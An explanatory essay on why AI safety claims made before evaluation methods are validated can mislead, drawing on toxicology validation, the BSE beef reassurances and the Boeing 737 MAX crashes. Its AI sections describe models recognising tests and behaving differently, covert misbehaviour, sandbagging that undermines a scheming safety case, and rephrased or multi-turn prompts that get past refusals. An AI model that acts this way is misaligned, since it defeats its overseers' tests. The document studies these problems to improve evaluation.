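# Premature safety certification of AI systems before evaluation methods are validated

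## What a safety certificate claims and how a test is validated

A safety certificate is a formal statement by a regulator, a developer or an outside body that a product or system meets a safety standard. An airliner needs one before it carries passengers, and a medicine needs something similar before doctors can prescribe it. "Assurance" is a better word for informal statements, such as those in a minister's interview or a company's blog post, because it covers anything meant to give other people grounds to rely on a system's safety. Either kind of statement is premature if it is made before anyone has shown that the tests behind it detect the risk in question. A premature certificate may still be correct, but nobody can know that when it is signed.

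Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, test each one before release and publish a report, called a system card, that describes the tests and their results. A test of what a model can do or tends to do counts as an evaluation when someone runs it to inform a decision, such as whether to release the model. Governments also use these results, and some laws now require audits. Everyone who relies on the results needs to know what it means when a test finds no problem.

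### Three statements that sound alike

Suppose a developer gives a language model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. The developer could then make three different claims. "It passed this test" only reports that result. The value of "We found no evidence of danger" depends on how likely the test was to find any. "It is safe" also covers untested requests and unanticipated users, and it depends on a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, which no test result can supply.

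Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, distinguish descriptive claims (the model scores X on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions) from normative ones (the model is safe enough to release). They would classify a claim by its use, so a number becomes part of a normative claim when a paper's abstract or conclusion uses it to argue for deployment. This rule also covers statements that are worded as reports but are usually taken as judgments that the model is safe. One of their examples is a summary in which an external red team (testers who act as attackers) found no "uplift" above threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, meaning no worrying amount of extra help to someone trying to build one. They write that the protocol of such tests and the reasons for the threshold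 are almost never published. Readers therefore learn the result but can't judge how thorough the testing was.

### Reliability and relevance

Toxicologists have faced a similar problem for decades, because regulators regularly have to decide whether to trust a new laboratory test, such as one for skin corrosion. Their standard reference is the *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), or Guidance Document 34, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The document defines validation as the process of establishing that a test is reliable and relevant for a stated purpose. A test is reliable if its protocol gives the same results in different laboratories and at different times. It is relevant if it correctly measures or predicts the effect the regulator cares about. A test can be reliable without being relevant, as a thermometer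 would be if it were used to measure blood pressure.

Validation studies quantify a test's relevance. Laboratories run the new test on reference chemicals whose effects are already known, ideally under code so that staff cannot guess which result to expect. The results give the test's sensitivity, the share of harmful substances it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless ones it clears. The OECD points out that a validated method may still prove too inaccurate for its proposed use, and that a method is never valid "in an absolute sense", only for a defined purpose. Some methods identify active substances well but inactive ones poorly. A positive result from a quick screening test can be enough to class a chemical as highly hazardous, while a negative result usually has to be followed by further tests before anyone decides whether the chemical is safe.

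The OECD wrote these principles for biological tests and added that they may also suit other tests. They would apply to an AI evaluation roughly as follows. The evaluator first names the hazard, such as a model helping a novice break into a hospital's network, and the decision at stake, such as whether to release the model. A written protocol fixes the prompts, the tools the model may use, the time limit and the scoring. A second team runs the protocol on the same version of the model and gets about the same result. Testers then run it on some models that have the capability and some that lack it, without knowing which are which. These models are the counterparts of reference chemicals, and this step would yield the test's sensitivity. Finally, someone compares the scores with the harm itself, or with the closest proxy they can safely observe.

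Toxicology has not always met this standard. Many older toxicity tests never went through formal validation, and regulators accept them on their record of use. Where a test addresses a new kind of effect and good reference data do not exist, the OECD accepts that a rigorous check of its predictive power may be impossible and asks for periodic review instead. The OECD's guidance is also becoming outdated. A presentation by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) lists newer methods, including computer-based ones, that have appeared in the 20 years since the guidance was published. *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a conference page from ESTIV, the European society for in-vitro toxicology, gives 2027 as the completion date for a revised version. Still, AI evaluations can hardly rely on a long record of use, as the older toxicity tests do, because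 the models and the tests both change within months.

### What a clean result is worth

In the simplest case, a system fails at random on some fraction *p* of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance is 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. A model that fails once in every hundred requests would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 300 trials. At that failure rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would have 10,000 failures daily.

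*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security firm's laboratory, builds on this rule to calculate how many clean prompts different claims need. The second and third rows of the table compare the hypothesis that the harm rate equals the one in the column heading with the hypothesis that it is half that rate.

| Claim | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
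|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this harm rate gets a clean run less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last row applies to a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. Seven of the eight public test suites Kaur examined have at least the 299 prompts needed for the top-left cell, but the largest, with 2,100, has too few for any cell in the 0.1% column. The harm rates are assumptions, and measured rates for frontier models are scarce, so the table is a guide to what could be learned from a given test, not a finding about any particular model.

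The 3/*n* rule depends on trials being both independent and representative. Benchmark writers tend to write a modest number of templates and then vary the wording, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in clusters of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each cluster, the usual statistical correction divides the effective number of trials by 3.4, so 300 clean trials count for about 88 and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. A clean run on one kind of prompt also places no limit on failures with another kind unless someone can link the two. Kaur compared two widely used sets of hostile prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. That comparison covers ordinary users. Real attackers may write prompts much closer to the benchmarks, but there is no large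 public collection of their attempts to check this against.

Many hazards do not occur at random. A model either can or cannot help to design a pathogen, so the value of a clean result depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of hazardous systems it detects. Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems carry some hazard and the test never raises a false alarm. At a sensitivity of 90%, it catches 180 of the 200 and misses 20. Those 20 are among 820 clean results, so a clean result lowers the chance of a hazard from 20% to 2.4%. At a sensitivity of 10%, the test catches 20 and misses 180, which are among 980 clean results, so a clean result lowers the chance only to 18.4%.

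The system card would contain the same sentence in both cases. An unvalidated test has no measured sensitivity, so the reader cannot tell whether 2.4% or 18.4% is closer to the truth. Running the test again does not help if it misses the hazard for the same reason each time. If the weaker test also raises a false alarm on 10% of safe systems, it flags safe and hazardous systems equally often, and a clean result leaves the chance that the system is hazardous at exactly 20%.

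Kaur argues that how informative a clean result is depends on the gap between how often an attack succeeds against unsafe models and how often it succeeds against acceptable ones. If a hypothetical attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed run gives more information than five failed runs of a campaign with rates of 90% and 85%. To measure the first rate, a laboratory needs to run the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability being tested for, and record how often the procedure finds it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the rate.

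### Why AI tests are hard to validate

In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, published lessons from its first year in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It thought the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification, by which it meant confident assurances that a particular system is safe. The institute held this view even though it had one of the largest evaluation teams in the world and had already tested several models before their release. It still thought evaluations were valuable as a snapshot of what a system can do, a check on companies' claims and a way to encourage better safeguards.

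Part of the difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through better instructions, extra training or added software tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and manages its steps, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. The model is now old, but the same problem can occur with newer ones. The first set-up had low sensitivity, and this could not be seen from its result. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit close to the most that a well-motivated user might.

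The institute's testing scheme starts with quick automated tests, and worrying results trigger slower work by experts. A hazard that the quick tests miss may therefore never reach the experts, which would make the whole scheme no more sensitive than the quick tests. The institute listed as an open question how far results from a lower tier of testing can stand in for those from a higher one, and it named false negatives as one way this could fail.

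Relevance is harder to establish for an AI test than for a chemical test, because checking directly whether a model enables a mass-casualty attack would be dangerous. Evaluators instead use proxies such as harmless laboratory tasks, questions about published biology, and breaking into practice computers. The closest substitute for a direct test is a trial that compares people using the model with people using ordinary internet search. Such trials are slow, and the AI Security Institute did not consider them practical for every capability of concern. It had also found that performance varied greatly between branches of cybersecurity, so a low score in one branch did not predict the scores in others.

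A reliable benchmark can also lose its relevance over time. It is saturated once most new models score near its limit, and it then no longer separates them. Kaur regards this as an inherent consequence of publishing test questions, because models come to refuse the familiar prompts but may still comply when a request is put in the past tense, in another language or inside a role-play. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) raises the related concern that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general capability, so an ordinary increase in computing power can be mistaken for progress on safety.

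Unlike a chemical in a toxicology test, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves. The best evidence that it matters comes from an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, which *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) summarises. Covert misbehaviour became more frequent when the researchers suppressed a model's written reasoning about its own situation, and rarer when they inserted reasoning about being in a test. Awareness therefore helped cause the measured result. It also undermines the positive control, because sensitivity measured on a model that does not notice the test may greatly overstate the test's sensitivity on one that does.

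It is much less clear how much to discount a given result when the model may have recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models, distinguishes whether a model can detect a test, whether detection changes its safety behaviour, and whether the model is merely reacting to the format of the prompt. It argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which of these was measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models frame their suspicions in different ways, and that reasoning that treats the prompt as a test of capabilities predicts compliance with it. The overall rate of awareness, which evaluators would most naturally try to reduce, can therefore mix cases with different effects on behaviour. Evaluators of one 2026 model disagreed even about how aware it was of being tested.

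Even a model that behaved identically in and out of tests would meet conditions in use that the tests left out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) relying on outdated information. This failure may appear only in real use, in which case pre-deployment testing is inadequate to catch it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) collects cases in which a system passes single-question tests but fails over a long conversation, when a user spreads a harmful goal across several innocent-looking requests. Systems with a lasting memory can also store misleading material in one session and act on it in another. The paper synthesizes other people's work and does not estimate how common such failures are.

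### What evaluations can still establish

Barnett and Thiergart argue that completing a dangerous task sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but that failing one shows very little, because there is no principled way to know that the elicitation was good enough. A rule-out, the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it did not show it in tests, needs an upper bound, which they think current methods cannot supply. They make a partial exception for human misuse. Evaluators who are better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, perhaps because only they can retrain it or remove its safeguards, could in principle show that attackers would fail too. They did not think that evaluations in 2024 came close to showing this, and the exception largely disappears once anyone can download the model.

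Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) claiming that a model lacked the situational awareness and stealth it would need for scheming. Scheming means covertly working against the people who oversee the model, and situational awareness is the model's understanding of its own circumstances. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) rejects the argument as unjustified. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness examined the same thing, whether the model notices that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the evidence was closer to three tests than to 11. The argument was also circular, because the results count as evidence of inability only if the model was not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and a model with situational awareness would have both the means and a motive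 to sandbag. The objection leaves the question of whether the model could scheme about as open as it was before the tests.

Kaur accepts most of these criticisms but resists the conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. They work quite well for common failures. If the question is whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run of 520 prompts, with no harmful answers, shifts the odds toward the lower rate by more than a factor of ten. Kaur adds that at this rate a clean run carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed failure. This comparison slightly overstates the clean run's advantage. A 1% rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges.

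The two positions are closer than they look because they concern different claims. A test can put an upper bound on how often a model fails under stated conditions if the trials are independent and resemble those conditions. Kaur agrees that one reproduced success can show that a model is capable of something, while no number of clean benchmark prompts can show that it is not. Very rare harms are also beyond what a benchmark can measure. The practical limit is 100,000 independent prompts, and a clean run of that size cannot halve the odds of the higher rate once that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody knows whether help with weapons of mass destruction falls in that range. If it does, Kaur recommends stating what other evidence the claim rests on instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

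How far skilled, adaptive testing can go beyond this remains in dispute. A testing campaign that reliably separated capable models from incapable ones could credibly rule out a capability after a few runs, and Kaur's formula allows for this. Barnett and Thiergart would doubt that success on a positive control carries over to a model that behaves differently under test, or that has abilities nobody thought to look for. Their position seems stronger for now, at least until laboratories start to publish the rates.

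Developers can already make the more modest claims, but they seldom publish the figures needed to support them. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. The model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, is fairly open but still omits a needed figure. It reports harmful output on four of 328 prompts, from which a reader can calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

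## British beef and BSE, 1988–1996

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, British ministers and their medical advisers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe to eat. BSE, a new disease, was spreading among the country's cattle, and no test could show whether it had reached people. It had infected people, and in March 1996 the government said that it probably had done so. The earlier statements were informal assurances, not formal certification, but they came from people the public would expect to know whether beef was safe.

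### Why an absence of human cases meant little

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) is a fatal brain disease of cattle that British vets first identified in 1986. It is a prion disease, in which a protein that the body normally makes takes on the wrong shape and causes other copies to do the same. Other prion diseases include scrapie in sheep and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare human dementia. Cattle caught BSE from feed containing the processed remains of other animals. People who ate infected tissue could develop a new human form, variant CJD, which is always fatal. *Conservation of vCJD Strain Properties After Extraction and In Vitro Propagation* (2023) dates its identification to 1995 and notes that it affects younger people than ordinary CJD.

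Infected cattle usually took about five years to show symptoms, and farmers sent most beef animals to slaughter well before that age. Destroying visibly sick animals therefore left many infected ones in the food supply, and vets had no test to identify them.

The delay is longer in people. Kuru, a prion disease that spread in Papua New Guinea when people ate their dead relatives at funerals, produced cases decades after exposure. Suppose contaminated food had infected 10,000 Britons in 1985 and nobody could fall ill in under nine years. Doctors in 1990 would have counted no cases, just as they would if the food had infected no one. Waiting for patients to appear was in effect a test with zero sensitivity, so finding none did not change the odds that people had been infected.

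### The Southwood report

In 1988 the government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to chair a working party on BSE. The working party presented its findings to the departments of health and agriculture in *Report of the Working Party on Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* (Southwood, 1989). It judged the risk to humans "remote" but added that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this assessment was wrong.

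The main argument was an analogy with scrapie. Sheep in Britain had carried scrapie for over 200 years, and nobody had found evidence that people caught it. This was much better evidence than the absence of human BSE cases, because two centuries is long enough for even a very slow disease to appear in people. But it applied to BSE only if BSE crossed between species no more easily than scrapie, which nobody had established.

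The warning about consequences mattered for policy as well as for tone. If, to use invented figures, the chance of transmission was one in a hundred and transmission would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll was 100 deaths, which would justify a fairly expensive precaution. Someone who hears only that the risk is "remote" doesn't learn how many people could die, and may reasonably conclude that nothing needs doing.

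The working party did not fully act on its own warning either. It recommended keeping certain cattle organs out of baby food, but did not recommend keeping them out of adults' food if the cattle looked healthy.

### Where the caveat was lost

The government kept the advisers' caveat when it first summarised their report for Parliament. On 16 February 1989 Donald Thompson, a junior agriculture minister, said in a written answer that there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans". In the same set of answers, he said that ministers had just received Southwood's report, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. The government's summary of the report for the House of Lords, in Hansard for the end of that month, includes the warning. The Commons version, in Hansard for 10 March, also includes it, but with "serious" in place of "extremely serious".

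On 4 April, Ron Davies, an opposition MP, asked whether the ministry had assessed the hazard from eating products of cattle that were incubating BSE but not yet ill. This was the most important gap in the protection then in force, since only visibly sick animals had to be destroyed. According to Hansard, Thompson replied only that the Southwood report had concluded that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. He gave no assessment of the animals Davies had asked about, and he omitted the earlier statement of what would follow if the conclusion was wrong.

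The statements became stronger the next year, as the evidence became more worrying. In May 1990 vets announced that a pet cat had died of a spongiform encephalopathy, which nobody had recorded in cats before. The case weakened the analogy with scrapie, though it did not prove that people were at risk. On 16 May the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, responded to the alarm by saying that beef could be "eaten safely by everyone", including children and hospital patients. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the press.

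Between February 1989 and May 1990, an opinion about probability became a statement that British beef was safe. No new test or study supported the change. Acheson consulted scientific advisers, who told him they saw no scientific reason to avoid British beef. But their advice reflected the evidence available in 1990, when there had been little time for evidence of human harm to accumulate.

Ministers' scientific advisers may also have softened the message. The later inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, recommended that an advisory committee should not "water down its formulated assessment of risk" for fear of alarming the public. The Independent reported the inquiry's finding that this had happened repeatedly during the epidemic. Southwood mostly blamed the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food. In *'Too secret...too late'* he called it too soft on industry and criticised its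 "over-optimistic interpretation of scientific advice". He was hardly a neutral witness, but the April answer to Davies fits his complaint.

### The precautions and their enforcement

The government banned the feeding of ruminant protein to cattle and sheep from 18 July 1988, before the working party had recommended anything, and in August ordered the slaughter of cattle suspected of having BSE. The most important measure for consumers was the offal ban, which John MacGregor, Gummer's predecessor, announced on 13 June 1989. From that November, slaughterhouses in England and Wales had to keep the brain, spinal cord, spleen, thymus, tonsils and intestines of cattle over six months old out of human food. These were the tissues thought most likely to carry the infection, so the ban also gave some protection against infected cattle that looked healthy.

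MacGregor presented the ban differently. In his Hansard answer, he first repeated that the working party regarded the risk to humans as remote, then introduced further action as "a matter of extreme prudence". A slaughterman could easily have taken this to mean that missing a piece of spinal cord did not matter very much.

Enforcement was poor. In 1995 a new national inspection service took over from local councils, and its officers found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that earlier checks had passed as fit to eat. Banned protein also still got into cattle feed, partly because the mills that made it also handled pig and poultry feed, which could still contain the protein. Tens of thousands of cattle born after the feed ban developed BSE.

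The Phillips Inquiry concluded that the widespread belief that BSE did not threaten human life had made people less rigorous in carrying out the measures against it. "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", the inquiry wrote in a passage quoted by the Independent, and it thought this was true even of many who could see the risk objectively. The assurance that beef was safe depended on the offal ban, but it also made people less careful about carrying out that ban.

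It is hard to say how much reassurance contributed to the poor enforcement. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 2001), Nick Brown, the Labour agriculture minister, stressed another of the inquiry's findings, that a "culture of deregulation" had made enforcement worse. Brown was attacking the previous Conservative government, but the two explanations could both be true. Southwood wrote that one might never know whether lax enforcement after 1989 had caused any deaths.

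### The reversal and the count of victims

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that doctors had identified ten cases of a new form of CJD in people under 42. The government's expert committee thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989. Within a week the European Union banned exports of British beef.

By the time the Phillips Inquiry reported in October 2000, 77 people had died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. Deaths peaked that year at 28, according to *Prion Diseases* (2021). *Prevalence in Britain of abnormal prion protein in human appendices* (Gill, Spencer and colleagues, 2020) gives a total of 178 known British cases, or roughly three per million in a population of about 60 million.

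In the ministers' defence, the risk to any one person eating beef did turn out to be remote, but nobody could have known that in 1990. Even after the first human cases appeared, projections of the eventual toll ranged from under a hundred deaths to tens of thousands.

Counts of clinical cases also leave out people who carry the infection without symptoms and might pass it on through donated blood or surgical instruments. There was no blood test for these carriers, so researchers tested stored appendices, because variant CJD, unlike other human prion diseases, leaves abnormal prion protein in the lymphoid tissue of the appendix and tonsils. *Prion Diseases* traces the idea to two patients whose appendices, removed eight months and two years before they fell ill, tested positive. These cases show that the method can find an infection early, but they provide little evidence of how many infections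 it misses or how long before symptoms the protein appears.

Gill and colleagues ran the third of three national surveys and compared it with the earlier two:

| Survey | Source of the appendices | Positive | Tested | Rate per million (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Operations in 1995–1999 | 3 | 12,674 | 237 (49–692) |
| Second | Operations in 2000–2012, patients born 1941–1985 | 16 | 32,441 | 493 (282–801) |
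| Third, older samples | Operations in 1962–1979 | 2 | 14,692 | 136 (16–492) |
| Third, newer samples | Patients born in 1996 or later | 5 | 14,824 | 337 (110–787) |

The widely quoted estimate that one Briton in 2,000 carries the abnormal protein comes from the second survey. In a population of 60 million, that would be about 30,000 people.

The third survey checked this figure using appendices from people who should have had almost no exposure to BSE, either because surgeons had removed the appendix before 1980 or because the patient was born after the main food controls were in place. If the test was detecting only BSE, few or none of these samples should have tested positive. The researchers had calculated that showing a real difference from the second survey would require no more than about two positives in 20,000 samples, but they found seven in 29,516.

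Gill and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that human tissue has a low background level of abnormal protein that is unrelated to BSE and may never lead to disease. The other is that people ate infected material from the late 1970s into the late 1990s. The dates of the positive samples somewhat favour the second explanation, because both of the older samples came from operations in 1977–1979 and all five of the newer ones from people born in 1996–2000. But the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it was not statistically significant. They consider neither explanation fully satisfactory. Settling the question would take a large survey of people never exposed to BSE.

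They also think it possible that none of the carriers will ever fall ill, given how few patients there have been. Genetics is one reason for caution. Each of a person's two copies of the prion gene can code for either of two amino acids, methionine or valine, at one position. Nearly all patients with variant CJD had methionine on both copies, but the last reported British patient had one of each, as did four of the seven people with positive samples in the third survey. *Prion Diseases* notes that this patient's case raised concern about a second wave. Britain still had precautions for blood transfusion and surgery when Gill and colleagues published in 2020.

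### The verdict of the Phillips Inquiry

The inquiry sat for 30 months and published 16 volumes. It cleared officials of the central charge, that they had lied. They believed the risk to people was remote and feared that an exaggerated public reaction would do needless damage. The inquiry judged the government's protective measures sensible but criticised their timing and enforcement.

The BSE Inquiry nevertheless called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. According to the Independent, Lord Phillips said that constant reassurance had misled the public while fears about health were growing. A minister who honestly believes that a risk is remote can still mislead people about how firm the evidence is. Brown told the Commons that ministers had known since February 1988 that civil servants were worried about a link to human health. He said the public had not heard of those worries.

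The Health Foundation, a British health charity, summarises the inquiry as finding that the adamant reassurance had undermined public confidence and that the public felt betrayed afterwards. This is the inquiry's judgment, not a before-and-after measurement of trust, so it doesn't show how much confidence was lost, how long the loss lasted, or how much of the anger was at the assurances rather than the disease. Saying "we think this is unlikely, but we can't yet test for it" would not have prevented the infections that had already happened, but the government would have had less to retract.

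The inquiry's main advice for the next new disease was that "uncertainty can justify action", and that government should be open about a risk even when it looks unlikely. In 2000, before the inquiry reported, the Food Standards Agency took over advice on food safety from a ministry that had also been responsible for promoting farmers' interests. Just Food, a trade publication, describes the agency as a response to the BSE crisis.

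## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2017–2020

Aviation regulators had tested aircraft for decades, whereas Britain had no test that could show whether BSE had reached people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used a mature process when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a malfunction, but nobody had tested whether they would do so with all the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

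### How MCAS worked

The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. It had larger engines, which tended to push the nose further up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. A wing loses lift if this angle gets too large. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

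The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, took part in the inquiries into both crashes. According to its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from either one could activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later, so a sensor stuck at a high value could make it push the nose down repeatedly. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's motor, and pilots then had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

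### The assumption about pilots

Aircraft makers class each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, which determines how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training are. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement, counter it at once without exceptional skill and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, cites FAA guidance that pilots should recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds.

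Boeing checked the classification in a flight simulator, where its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and they felt the controls become heavier. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor. On a real flight, the same fault would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test may have been repeatable, but it was easier for pilots than the real fault would be in flight.

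In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but later found no record of having told the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told committee staff that he had not known about the result until 2020, but had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. Boeing had good reason to investigate how often airline pilots would fail to respond in time, which a single slow response could not show.

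As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. It also found that the existing qualitative methods were not "very satisfactory". The NTSB thought better, validated methods probably existed by 2019, but the FAA still did not require manufacturers to use them.

### How MCAS grew during development

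Boeing first designed MCAS for moderately high speeds. In March 2016 it decided to revise the system to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speeds. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator, and Boeing left the classification unchanged.

Boeing also left other parts of the safety analysis out of date. According to a presentation on MCAS's development that Boeing gave the FAA in December 2018, and that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later obtained, Boeing had analysed the effects of single and multiple failures before the design changed and had not repeated the analysis. Its hazard table still gave the preliminary limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Engineers had identified a false reading from one sensor as a possible failure but had left it out of the analysis, citing "Engineering judgment". They had also considered repeated activations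 no worse than a single one. Yet in June 2016 a Boeing employee had written in an email that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far from where it should be.

In March 2016, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Pilots were the only protection if a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and most of them had never heard of the system.

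Boeing told the FAA that none of this had broken any rules, and the FAA's review in early 2019 also found no violations. The House committee argued that the requirements themselves were flawed if an aircraft model could meet all of them and still crash twice in five months.

### What the FAA delegated

Manufacturers write their own safety assessments, which the FAA reviews and accepts. The FAA also lets some of a manufacturer's employees act on its behalf, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, these employees could approve design changes, so they were checking their employer's work, as AI developers do when they assess their own models.

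After the second crash, the FAA asked nine foreign aviation authorities to join it in examining how it had certified the flight controls. The resulting Joint Authorities Technical Review published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who held FAA authority. Delegation can work if the regulator understands a design well enough to decide which parts to check itself, but the FAA did not understand MCAS that well.

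### The first crash and the directive

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the pilots countered it each time until the final few.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same fault. They countered several activations before the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight, and they landed safely. This supports Boeing and the FAA's view that the runaway stabiliser procedure could deal with the fault, but even these pilots did not carry it out at the first activation.

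On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that listed nine possible signs of the fault, such as the stick shaker and disagreeing airspeed readings. Pilots who saw any of these together with unwanted stabiliser movement were to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the motor disconnected for the rest of the flight. The directive did not mention MCAS. Steve Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator in 2019, told the House committee that the agency had removed the name from a draft because an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the list did not help pilots tell an MCAS failure from other problems. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training.

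Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later. On 27 November one of its officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system", and that a software fix might take about six weeks. The fleet could keep flying until then. The directive was therefore a provisional assurance, and it relied on the same untested assumption about pilots as the original certificate, although pilots now had written instructions.

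### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

On 3 December the FAA completed a risk analysis using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the analysis estimated 15.4 further fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's life if nobody fixed MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says this estimate already took the directive into account. The public learned of the analysis only a year later, when the committee released it.

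A TARAM analysis assigns a probability to each step in the chain of events from a fault to a crash. For the MAX, the FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a life of 30 years and one crew in 100 failing to respond correctly. It also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground. If every failed response led to a crash, the predicted 15.4 crashes would mean about 1,540 flights on which a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. Any percentage error in the assumed share of crews who fail produces the same percentage error in the predicted number of crashes.

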